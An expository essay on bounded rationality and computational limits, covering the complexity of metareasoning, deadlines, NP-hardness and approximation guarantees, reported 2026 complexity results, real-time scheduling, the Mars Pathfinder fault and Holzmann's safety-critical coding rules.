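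Deciding whether any division of the time reaches a given saving is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. The proof converts the knapsack problem, in which one packs valuable items under a weight limit, into a problem of dividing time. Each item becomes a program that saves nothing during a set-up period equal to the item's weight, then saves at a steady rate until the total reaches the item's value. Fast methods exist if no program has such a delay and each extra minute saves no more than the one before.

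The problem is also only mildly hard. If the newspaper divides its five hours into whole minutes, it can build a table of the most it can save in each number of minutes, adding one city at a time. For three cities, this takes fewer than 140,000 steps, which a laptop can do in a tiny fraction of a second.

In the second problem, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at one of three sites, or not dig at all. Gold is worth 5 but has one chance in eight of being there. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, each with an even chance. Digging and finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. Without tests, the robot should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average. A test for silver takes three units of time, and tests for gold or copper take two each. The gold test is right 14 times in 15, and the others are always right. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first,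 then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it does not. This raises the average to about 2.28. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether a given test is an optimal first test is NP-hard, even if each option allows at most one test with two possible results.

In the last problem, the robot has stopped at a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth nothing, but a wrong guess destroys the robot. It can test whether it is indoors, whether a dropped object makes a sound and whether it can walk around the gap. If there is time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because only that test can identify the gap by itself. If there is time for two, it should drop the object first and use the result to choose the second test. Planning both tests together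 in this way gives an average of 5/12, while picking the most useful test at each step, starting with the indoor check, gives only 1/3.

Planning such a series of tests is NP-hard even when the true state fixes every answer. When several answers are possible, it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that some of those problems are much harder than any in NP. The results rule out a fast method that is exactly right in every case (unless P = NP), but they allow approximations, such as rough estimates of what one more computation is worth. Conitzer and Sandholm did not intend the results as an argument against metareasoning. They left open how hard the problems are when time is unlimited but using it lowers the payoff, and suggested "meta-metareasoning" as a topic for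 future work.

### What a deadline settles

A hard limit ends the regress much more simply. If the dispatcher has ten minutes and every step of thought takes at least a second, the dispatcher can take at most 600 steps across all levels, including those spent choosing a method. Finding the best way to spend the ten minutes may still be very hard, but the dispatcher will stop thinking when time runs out. Lipman accepts a limit on steps when an agent must decide by a certain time. He calls it "rather artificial" when there is no deadline, because there should usually be time for one more computation.

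One objection is that the depot manager still had to decide on ten minutes. In principle, the manager could spend a week making that decision and another week judging whether the first week was well spent.

A rough limit on planning time may be good enough. Suppose that after t minutes of planning, the dispatcher's route costs $100/t more than the best one, and that planning costs $1 a minute. The total loss is 100/t + t dollars, which reaches its minimum of $20 at ten minutes. A limit of five or twenty minutes raises it only to $25. If the manager already knows that the limit is within a factor of two of the best one, a better limit can save at most $5 a morning. Over 250 mornings that is $1,250, or about 21 hours of planning at the same rate, and spending longer than that on improving the limit would cost more than it could save.

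This argument assumes that the manager already has a fair idea of the numbers, since a limit of one minute or of 100 minutes would cost $101 a morning, five times the minimum. It also assumes that every morning is alike. If some routes are easy and others are hard, a dispatcher who can see how the planning is going may do better by stopping early on some days and continuing on others. A fixed limit takes little effort to apply because it ignores what the planner learns along the way, but that information is sometimes worth having. Buying exactly six offers for a house had the same drawback.

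The case for a hard limit is therefore strongest when the deadline is real, as when the van has to leave at eight, or when one person can set a limit for hundreds of similar decisions. It is weakest for a single unfamiliar decision with no deadline, where nobody knows even roughly how much thought would be worthwhile.

### Good deliberation and bad choices

A sensible way of deciding sometimes produces a poor decision. The economist Frank Knight noticed this in 1921 when discussing a boy who picks berries without drawing curves of utility and effort. He wrote that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth.

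Thorstad gives the example of someone booking a hotel for a conference. She will take the first room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This is a reasonable way to find a room quickly, but it leads her to pass over an excellent $100 hotel six miles away and book a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Was the booking rational?

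Under Simon's definition, behaviour is procedurally rational if it comes from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects that this makes it impossible to criticise the result of a sensible process. His example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so it may be reasonable to let most of them stand, but Thorstad thinks accepting this one is still irrational. A defender of Simon could reply that the answer is wrong but not irrational, just as a doctor can follow good practice and still misdiagnose a patient.

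The philosopher Michael Slote would accept the booking because it is good enough. He applies the same standard to someone who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could get more without extra delay or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see why the seller should turn down free money, which she could at least give to charity. He adds that people who learn they have booked the wrong hotel usually want to change the booking rather than defend it as satisfactory.

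Thorstad concludes that the hotel guest deliberated rationally but booked irrationally. The effort of searching counts when comparing ways of choosing a hotel, but it does not make the worse hotel any better. This removes Knight's paradox, because the two judgments apply to different things. Weatherson is less strict. Two cans of chickpeas almost never have the same expected utility, since one may have a more faded label or be slightly harder to reach, yet David can rationally take either. On Thorstad's standard, taking the slightly worse can would be irrational, although he allows that rationality may come in degrees, so that a very good choice could be highly rational without being the best. Weatherson's verdict on the chickpeas is much closer to how people use the word "rational", but Thorstad's verdict on the hotel seems at least as natural as Weatherson's.

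The choice of words matters more when it has consequences for someone. Thorstad imagines a mother who is so busy feeding her children and paying the bills that she borrows more than she can repay, and the family loses its home. He argues that her family can blame her for taking the loan, so taking it must have been irrational, even though she divided her attention as well as she could. This argument is doubtful, because many people would not blame her. But suppose a government gives housing only to people who did not lose their homes through their own irrational choices. She would get a home if it judged how she divided her attention, but not if it judged the loan.

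## What complexity theory says about finding the best answer, from 1971

Anyone deciding how long to work on a problem would like to know how much work it needs. In the 1960s nobody knew whether route planning was slow because the problem was inherently hard or because the right method hadn't been found. The Held–Karp algorithm had cut the time for 20 stops from years to under a second, and another good idea might have done the same for 2,000.

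Computer scientists needed a definition of "fast" that would not change with every new machine. The usual one is polynomial time, which the mathematician Jack Edmonds argued for in 1965. A procedure runs in polynomial time if, on an input of size n, it never takes more steps than a constant times some fixed power of n, such as 5n². On a computer 1,000 times faster, an n² procedure can handle inputs about 32 times as large in the same time, but a 2ⁿ procedure can handle only about ten more items. A procedure that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would meet the definition despite being too slow to use, but such cases rarely come up.

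P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some procedure can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a procedure can check in polynomial time. "Is there a route under 100 kilometres?" belongs to NP because the route itself is the proof, and checking it only requires adding up the distances. Finding such a route may take far longer. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are different.

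A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time procedure for it would give one for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that such problems exist, and Leonid Levin did so independently in the Soviet Union. Cook's example was satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of values for true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. His proof turns any procedure for checking proposed solutions into a formula. The checker's whole run can be written as a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. Each square depends on only a few squares in the row before, so short conditions can describe how each row follows from the one before. Some choice of values satisfies all the conditions exactly when some proposed solution would pass the check.

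In 1972 Richard Karp, co-author of the routing method, listed 21 NP-hard problems, including packing a knapsack, scheduling jobs and finding a round trip on a road network that visits every town once. The round-trip problem is easy to convert into route planning. If the distance between two towns is set to 1 when a road joins them and 2 when none does, a tour of n towns has length n exactly when it uses only real roads. A fast method for finding the shortest tour would therefore also solve the round-trip problem quickly.

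Karp's list also included integer programming, which can express almost any planning problem. In 1958 Ralph Gomory had published a general method for it that always finished, but nobody could guarantee that it would finish quickly. After 1972, anyone hoping for a fast general optimiser knew that it would also have to solve every other problem in NP. William Gasarch gives two reasons to think this impossible in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity: many people have tried and failed to find a fast method for SAT, and such a method would put all of NP in P. He finds the second more compelling, though neither is a proof.

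### Checking one's own beliefs

Philosophers often assume that a rational person's beliefs are consistent. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak asked what it would take to check this. The obvious method is a truth table, which has one row for each possible combination of true and false propositions. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for 20 billion years, then the estimated age of the universe. The computer could not finish the table for 138 logically independent propositions.

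The arithmetic is correct. The table has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, and the computer would check about 1.1 × 10⁴¹ of them. With today's estimate of 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe, 136 propositions would already give too many rows for the computer to finish.

But checking beliefs with a truth table is as crude as trying every route. If each belief is a condition on at most three variables, checking consistency is a problem called 3-SAT. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the best general method known in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables. For 138 variables that is roughly 10¹⁶ steps, or four months at a billion steps a second, and a good modern program usually needs less than a second. Cherniak's better argument relied on Cook's theorem. Checking consistency is SAT, so every known method takes exponential time on some inputs, and people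 have far more than 138 beliefs.

Cherniak concluded that rationality requires a person to draw some, but not all, of the useful conclusions that follow from their beliefs, and to remove some, but not all, of the contradictions. He imagined a man, Smith, who knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match is burning, yet holds it over a petrol tank to see whether the tank is empty. Cherniak thought people fail to connect their beliefs in this way because they search only part of their memory, as a full search would take too long. His standard is vague because it doesn't specify which conclusions Smith should have drawn. But it does explain how someone can make this mistake and still count as having beliefs, which a standard of perfect consistency cannot.

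A belief network represents degrees of belief by giving each variable a table of probabilities that depends only on the variables that directly influence it. A van's lateness might depend on traffic, and traffic on the weather. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. This is because any formula can be turned into a network in which a fair coin decides each of the formula's n variables and a final variable is true exactly when the formula is. The probability that the final variable is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

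Estimates look more promising when there is no evidence to take into account. Someone who wants to know how often the van is late can simulate 18,445 mornings and count. The answer will be within one percentage point with at least 95 per cent confidence, however large the network. But to estimate the chance that it snowed, given that three vans were late and a bridge was closed, they have to discard every simulated morning on which those things did not happen. If that combination occurs on one morning in a billion, almost no simulated mornings are left to count.

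Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating these probabilities with a guaranteed error of at most 0.49 is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it in every case unless P = NP. Answering "one half" every time already guarantees an error of at most 0.5. In the coin-toss network, a method with the 0.49 guarantee could be used to solve the formula. It would first estimate the probability that the first coin came up "true", given that the final variable is true. If the estimate is above one half, the real probability cannot be zero, so some solution makes that coin's variable true. Otherwise the real probability cannot be one, so some solution makes it false. Fixing the variables one after another in this way produces a solution to the formula, if it has one.

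The proof relies on probabilities at or very near 0 and 1. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a fast method for estimating probabilities in networks without such extremes. A designer of a diagnostic system may therefore be able to avoid the hard cases by leaving out near-certainties, though the system would lose some accuracy.

### Approximation with a guarantee

If P and NP differ, no fast procedure can always find the best answer to an NP-hard problem, but one may still always come close. For route planning, the simplest guarantee is a tour at most twice as long as the best one. It requires the distances to be metric, meaning that going from one stop to another through a third is never shorter than going direct. *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time* (Azarmehr and Behnezhad, 2026) outlines the argument. The procedure first finds the shortest network of links that connects all the stops, which is easy.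 This network cannot be longer than the best tour, because removing one leg from that tour leaves a connected network too. The procedure then walks round the network using every link twice, but goes straight to the next new stop whenever the walk would return to an old one. The resulting tour is at most twice as long as the best one.

In 1976 Nicos Christofides reduced the factor to 3/2. Instead of doubling every link, he took the stops where an odd number of links met and joined them in pairs, with the least total length of added links. Alternate links of the best tour through these stops form two such pairings, so the shorter one is at most half the length of the best tour. The factor of 3/2 stood until 2020, when Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan reduced it by at least 10⁻³⁶.

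Guarantees can be much better when the distances have more structure. Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026), in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for $\beta$-TSP*, study routes on which a detour is always longer than the direct leg by some minimum proportion, as can happen when every stop adds unloading time. If every leg takes between 10 and 15 minutes, any route is within 50 per cent of the best. The previous guarantee was 42 per cent, and theirs is 29 per cent. They compute two routes by different methods and keep the shorter. One method gives a better guarantee when stops are far from their nearest neighbours, and the other when they are close.

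A planner may not even be able to look up all the distances. Azarmehr and Behnezhad show how to use far fewer than n² distances to estimate the length of the best tour to within a factor slightly below two, with a two-in-three chance of success. Yu Chen, Sampath Kannan and Sanjeev Khanna had earlier proved that an arbitrarily accurate estimate needs about n² distances.

The knapsack problem allows a more flexible trade-off between accuracy and time. If each of n items fits in the knapsack by itself and the most valuable is worth V, a solver can choose an acceptable loss ε, such as 0.01 for one per cent, and round every value down to a multiple of εV/n. Rounding loses at most εV in total, which is at most a fraction ε of the best value, since the most valuable item alone is worth V. Because there are now few possible totals, a table can record the lightest way to reach each one. Filling it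 takes about n³/ε steps. For 100 items and a loss of one per cent, that is 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second. Reducing the acceptable loss to 0.1 per cent would take ten times as long.

No such guarantee is possible for routes with arbitrary distances. If each missing road in the round-trip problem has a length of 1,000n instead of 2, any tour that uses one is more than 1,000 times as long as a tour that uses only real roads. A method that always found a tour within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest would therefore show whether the round trip exists. The same argument works for every other fixed factor.

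For some problems, the exact limit of fast approximation is now known, assuming that P and NP differ. Suppose a city wants as few cameras as possible at its junctions, but every street must have one at one end or both. A worker can pick any street without a camera, put one at each end, and repeat until every street is covered. Every solution needs a separate camera for each street picked, so the worker uses at most twice the minimum. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. A companion proof covers Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a group in two to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. It shows that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a higher fraction of the best result than Michel Goemans and David Williamson's method from the 1990s, which guarantees about 87.8 per cent.

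The same release settled the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as the idea that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that many optimisation problems are therefore NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard technique does.

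| Problem | What fast methods can guarantee | What is NP-hard to guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route, arbitrary distances | No fixed factor | Any fixed factor |
| Route, metric distances | Just under 1.5 times the best | Less than 1.008 times |
| Route, all distances 1 or 2 | 1.143 times | Less than 1.0019 times |
| Route between points on a plane | Any factor above 1 | The best route |
| Knapsack | Any fraction of the best value below 1 | The best value |
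| Fewest cameras | Twice the minimum | Any fixed factor below 2 |
| Max-Cut | 87.8 per cent of the best | Any fixed fraction above that |

For metric routes, the best possible guarantee is still known only to lie between 0.8 and 50 per cent above the shortest route. Marek Karpinski, Michael Lampis and Richard Schmied established the lower figure in 2015.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The first tour of Korea's bars that Keld Helsgaun computed was within 0.09 per cent of the optimum, much closer than the guaranteed 50 per cent. Both the guarantee and NP-hardness concern the worst inputs, which a dispatcher may never meet.

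SAT is the best evidence for this objection. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check chip designs, with formulas that can have millions of variables. A typical solver guesses the value of one variable and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds a small set of choices responsible, adds a condition that forbids that combination, and undoes some of its guesses. One added condition can rule out a huge number of assignments. The method works well because practical formulas tend to be highly structured. Cook's translation, which seemed discouraging for general optimisers, also lets engineers turn scheduling and planning problems into formulas for the same solver.

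Yet these programs can fail on short, simple formulas. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning they use needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n holes. Similarly, for routing, *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs sets of points on a plane for which the running time of Concorde, a leading exact solver, grows exponentially. The lower bound that such solvers start from was already very close to the length of the best tour, so the usual warning sign, a large gap between the two, was missing.

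The objection shows that designers should try an exact solver before giving up on the best answer. But even a solver that nearly always finishes in a second is an unbounded procedure, so anyone who needs an answer by eight o'clock has to add a cut-off and a plan for what to do if the solver has found nothing by then. The annual SAT Competition has usually allowed 5,000 seconds per formula, and even the winners leave some formulas unsolved.

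### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time procedure solves 3-SAT, but a slower procedure might still need far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c above zero, every procedure for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, states that if a formula's conditions can be long enough, no procedure is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

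Both are false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a procedure which, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), solves 3-SAT in a time dominated by

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

As n grows, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c. The procedure also counts the solutions, and it works for conditions of any fixed length. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of that refutation on 16 October without human input. Both companies published computer-checked proofs.

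Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer work. One such problem is finding k people who all know each other in a group of n. Trying every set of k people takes about nᵏ steps, and ETH implied that no method could greatly reduce the exponent. SETH implied that no method could check whether any two of n calendars have no free slot in common in much fewer than n² steps. It implied the same limit for counting the edits needed to turn one text into another. Fortnow points out that these limits may still be correct, but nobody now has a good argument for them.

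The lower bound for route planning no longer holds, but the new procedure doesn't make planning routes any faster. A short translation turns 3-SAT into route planning, so under ETH route planning also needed exponential time. Using the new procedure to plan routes requires translating route planning into 3-SAT, which makes the problem much bigger. A straightforward translation needs a variable for each stop in each position on the route, or 400 variables for 20 stops. A modest reduction in an exponent of 400 still leaves far more work than Held–Karp's 2²⁰.

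A subexponential procedure can also be far slower than a polynomial one. For a formula with a million variables, assuming base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1 in the O, exhaustive search takes 2^1,000,000 steps and the new bound is about 2^967,000, while an n³ procedure would need only about 2⁶⁰. The older 1.307ⁿ method would be faster than the new one, at about 2^386,000 steps. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that its best procedure is exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, a size no computer could store.

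Two other well-known conjectures were refuted in the same month. One was that finding the shortest path between every pair of junctions on a map of n junctions takes essentially n³ steps. Gasarch reports that Anthropic reduced the exponent to 2.9995 for whole-number distances. On a map with a million junctions, this would save less than one per cent of the work, even if the new method had no overheads. The other was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes essentially n² steps. The exponent is now 1.9992. Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis, that for some c between 0 and 1 no procedure solves 3-SAT in 2^(nᶜ) steps. The new results do not come close to refuting this hypothesis.

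### What the case for bounded designs assumes

The results on Karp's problems, belief networks and approximation all assume that P and NP differ, but they don't depend on ETH. The refutation of ETH still weakens one of Gasarch's two reasons for believing that P and NP differ, because able people had failed for decades to solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, and it turned out to be possible. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow had grouped SETH with the Unique Games Conjecture as assumptions that nobody was likely to disprove soon. Ten years later, the Unique Games Conjecture was proved and SETH was refuted within three weeks of each other. Gasarch's other reason is unaffected, because ETH never had support comparable to Cook's theorem.

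P versus NP remains open. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems on 6 October 2026, but Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proven result is that calculating the permanent of a square grid of numbers takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, while polynomially many are enough for the determinant, another quantity calculated from such a grid. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have regarded this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

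Someone designing a system today needs much weaker assumptions, because they can use only methods that exist, and nobody has one that is guaranteed to find the best route through 200 stops in ten minutes. This would be true even if P equalled NP, as long as nobody had found the polynomial-time procedure or it took n¹⁰⁰ steps. The unproved assumptions matter more to someone deciding whether to spend years looking for a better method, or whether a limit set today will still make sense in 20 years. The van's departure time would still limit planning, but a practical polynomial-time method for SAT would remove the case for approximate routing almost at once.

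Some limits do not depend on any unproved assumption. For example, a near-exact estimate requires looking up about n² distances. In chess, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an n × n board, without a 50-move rule, takes time that grows exponentially with n. Their theorem puts no limit on the ordinary 8 × 8 game, because it has a fixed number of positions. The case against perfect play there still depends on Shannon's estimate of that number.

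## Engineering for hard deadlines and fixed memory, from 1973

Complexity theory describes how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger. For an airbag controller, the problem is always the same size, since the program reads a few sensors and decides whether to fire. Its designer needs to know the longest time, in milliseconds, that this could take. An airbag that inflates after the driver's head has hit the steering wheel is useless, even if the program correctly detected the crash. Similarly, a flight controller that calculates the correct elevator angle for where the aircraft's nose was pointing half a second ago may make the aircraft pitch more instead of less. Engineers therefore count a late answer as wrong. Mok (1983) observed in *Fundamental Design Problems of Distributed Systems for the Hard-Real-Time Environment* that a program can carry out the intended algorithm correctly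 and still fail because its timing differs from what its designers assumed.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers usually classify deadlines by what happens when a program misses one, and *RTGPU* (2025) gives typical definitions. A deadline is hard if missing it can be catastrophic, as in flight control or medical monitoring. It is firm if the system discards the late result, as when a camera identifies a parcel that has already passed the sorting gate. It is soft if lateness only lowers quality, as in video streaming. The dispatcher's eight o'clock departure resembles a firm deadline, because a late plan is worthless but harms nobody.

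In practice the categories overlap. Akesson, Nasri and colleagues (2021), in *A comprehensive survey of industry practice in real-time systems*, asked engineers how often the most time-critical functions in their systems could miss a deadline without causing a failure. Only 15 per cent answered "never". Another 45 per cent said some misses were tolerable, and 35 per cent did not know. The researchers recruited mostly through their own contacts, so the figures may not hold for the whole industry. One plausible reason for the tolerance is that a controller that misses one cycle often leaves a motor at its previous setting and corrects it a few milliseconds later. Lipari and Palopoli (2015) argued that engineers should reconsider many systems they had traditionally treated as hard.

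### The longest a program can take

The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest it can take on a particular processor, over all possible inputs and starting conditions. Suppose a program reads a sensor repeatedly until two readings in a row agree. Each reading takes 0.1 milliseconds and the program usually needs two or three, so it usually finishes within 0.3 milliseconds. But a faulty sensor might never give the same reading twice in a row, and the program would then run forever. So the program has no worst-case execution time, and nobody can promise that it will meet a deadline. If the programmer allows at most 20 readings, the loop takes no more than about 2 milliseconds, but the programmer must then decide what the program should do if no two readings in a row agree.

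No analysis tool can find the worst-case time of every program. *WCET Basics*, from Hamburg University of Technology, explains that anyone with such a tool could determine whether any given program ever stops by checking whether its worst-case time was finite. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs. Engineers avoid the problem by writing only programs whose loops have known limits.

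Even then, the exact figure is hard to find, because nobody knows which input is the slowest. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) reports that most of industry ran a program on a set of test cases and took the longest time observed, which generally underestimates the worst case. Static analysis examines every path through the program, using a simplified model of the processor. It gives a time that the program cannot exceed, provided the model is right, but usually overestimates the worst case.

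On simple processors, the limit on running time for two pieces of code run in succession was the sum of their separate limits. Modern processors keep recently used instructions and data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and the time for a single instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on what ran before it. Even assuming the slowest case at every step can underestimate the total time. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307, finding an instruction in the cache can make the whole program slower. The processor predicts which way the program will branch and fetches instructions in advance, and a wrong prediction replaces useful contents of the cache. If the instruction is missing from the cache, the delay can prevent the wrong prediction, which would have added more time than the delay.

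Measurement remains more common than proof. In the survey, 67 per cent of respondents used measurement-based tools and 34 per cent used static analysis, including 24 per cent who used both.

### Sharing one processor among several tasks

A single processor often has to run several tasks with different deadlines. In 1973 Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, gave a simple test for whether all the deadlines are guaranteed to be met. The test covers tasks that repeat at regular intervals, such as pointing an antenna at a moving spacecraft. Task i repeats every T_i milliseconds, needs at most C_i milliseconds of processor time per run, and must finish each run before the next is due. Its utilisation, C_i/T_i, is the share of the processor's time that it needs.

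In the simplest arrangement, each task has a fixed priority and interrupts any task with a lower one. Liu and Layland proved that the best order is rate-monotonic, which means that tasks with shorter periods have higher priority. If any fixed order meets every deadline, this one does. With rate-monotonic priorities, n tasks always meet their deadlines if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{C_i}{T_i}\le n\left(2^{1/n}-1\right)$$

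Suppose an aircraft's computer spends 1 millisecond reading gyroscopes every 4 milliseconds, 1 millisecond moving the control surfaces every 5 milliseconds, and 2 milliseconds updating a display every 10 milliseconds. The utilisation is 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.65. The limit for three tasks is about 0.78, so no task will ever be late.

One can also check this directly, because a task takes longest to finish when it becomes ready to run at the same moment as every task with a higher priority. If all three become ready together, the gyroscope task runs during the first millisecond, the control task during the second and the display task during the third and fourth. The display task therefore never takes more than 4 of its 10 milliseconds. The other two tasks use 5 of the first 10 milliseconds, so the display task could grow from 2 milliseconds to 5 and still finish on time. The processor would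 then be busy 95 per cent of the time, far above the formula's limit of 78 per cent.

The formula is cautious because it has to cover the most awkward combinations of periods. Consider one task that takes 2 milliseconds every 5 and another that takes 3 every 7. If they start together, the first runs until time 2, the second until time 5, and the first again until time 7, when the second must already have finished. The second task has no time to spare, even though the processor is busy only 83 per cent of the time. For two tasks whose periods differ by less than a factor of two, the worst case has this same pattern, with C₁ = T₂ − T₁ and C₂ = 2T₁ − T₂. If r is the ratio T₂/T₁, the utilisation is

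$$\frac{C_1}{T_1}+\frac{C_2}{T_2}=r+\frac{2}{r}-2$$

This is smallest when r = √2, where it equals 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. The limit falls to 0.72 for ten tasks and approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, as the number of tasks grows. A designer who relies on the formula alone may therefore have to leave 31 per cent of the processor idle or give it work that has no deadline. Choosing periods that are multiples of one another, such as 5, 10 and 20 milliseconds, avoids the loss.

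Another solution is earliest-deadline-first scheduling, which always runs the task whose deadline is nearest. In the example with periods of 5 and 7, the first task becomes ready again at time 5 but isn't due until time 10. The second is due at time 7, so it keeps running. This lets the second task take up to 4.2 milliseconds instead of 3. Liu and Layland proved that this method meets every deadline if total utilisation is at most 1. No method can do better, since tasks with a higher total need more time than the processor has.

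Yet fewer than 17 per cent of the survey's respondents used earliest-deadline-first scheduling, and in avionics the figure was 3 per cent. Fixed priorities were more than three times as common overall. One likely reason is that with fixed priorities, a task that runs for too long can delay only lower-priority tasks, while under earliest-deadline-first it may delay any other task.

Liu and Layland assumed that tasks do not have to wait for one another. If they do, this protection disappears. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) describes how such waiting made the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft's computer reset repeatedly. Eight times a second, one task had to finish distributing data from the instruments before another set up the next cycle. The distributing task had high priority, but it sometimes needed a software lock that the low-priority weather task was holding. Medium-priority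 tasks kept interrupting the weather task before it could release the lock, so the distributing task missed its deadline. The computer then reset itself, as designed, which kept the data already collected but postponed the rest of the day's work.

Reeves, who led the software team, says testing before launch had not covered data rates as high as those on Mars. The team reproduced the fault on Earth in less than 18 hours. They fixed it by switching on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the task waiting for it. The operating system's supplier had left this feature off by default to improve performance.

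### Ten rules for safety-critical code

A scheduling test needs a worst-case time for every task, so engineers restrict how programmers may write the code. In *The Power of Ten* (2006), Holzmann proposed ten rules for programs on which lives depend, such as those in aircraft and nuclear power stations. He worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had built Pathfinder. Most coding guidelines contained well over a hundred rules and had little effect on what programmers did. Holzmann kept his list short enough to remember and made the rules specific enough for software to check.

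His first three rules deal with time and memory. The first bans jumps from one part of the program to another and recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. If a program has no recursion, a tool can map which functions call which, find the longest chain of calls and calculate how much memory that chain needs.

The second rule requires every loop to have a maximum number of repetitions that a tool can confirm without running the program. If a loop follows a chain of records to its end, the programmer can add a counter that triggers an error when it passes the limit, so that a damaged chain that leads back to itself cannot keep the program looping forever. Developers now cap the steps an AI agent may take in much the same way. The rule exempts loops meant to run forever, such as the one that schedules tasks, but a tool must be able to prove that they never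 end.

Under the third rule, a program must allocate all its memory when it starts. Routines that allocate memory later can take an unpredictable amount of time. Programs that use them may also run out of memory, fail to free it or keep using it after freeing it.

The other seven rules make mistakes easier to find:

| Rule | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Keep each function to one printed page, or about 60 lines | A reader can understand and check it as a unit |
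| Include an average of at least two checks per function for conditions that should never occur, and act if one fails | More checks catch more errors |
| Make each piece of data visible to as little of the program as possible | Less code can corrupt it, and faults are easier to trace |
| Check the values that go into a function and the result that comes back | Errors do not pass unnoticed |
| Limit automatic rewriting of the code before compilation | Ten optional sections could produce 1,024 versions to test |
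| Restrict pointers, which refer to data or functions by their location in memory | Tools can follow the data and rule out hidden recursion |
| Turn on every compiler warning, analyse the code daily and remove the cause of each warning | Warnings that look mistaken sometimes turn out to be right |

Holzmann reported that his laboratory was trying the rules with "encouraging results", but he gave no error rates for code written with and without them. The first three rules can be justified without such figures, because a program with unlimited loops has no guaranteed finishing time. The argument for limiting functions to 60 lines relies more on experience.

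### Controllers that never finish optimising

Some controllers solve an optimisation problem repeatedly. In model predictive control, a computer might measure the temperature of a chemical reactor every minute, plan the next 20 heater settings, apply the first and then make a new plan. The usual proofs that the temperature would settle at its target assumed that the computer found the best plan every time. If the reactor responds in a complicated way, the computer may not be guaranteed to find the best plan within the minute.

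Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999), in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, showed that it does not have to. The computer needs only a feasible plan, meaning one that respects all the limits and ends in a region near the target where a simple rule is known to work. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*, explain why. After applying the first setting, the computer can drop it from the plan and use the simple rule to add a setting at the end. If the model is accurate, the result is another feasible plan, ready before any new optimisation begins. Its predicted cost satisfies

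$$V_{\text{new}}\le V_{\text{old}}-\ell(x,u)$$

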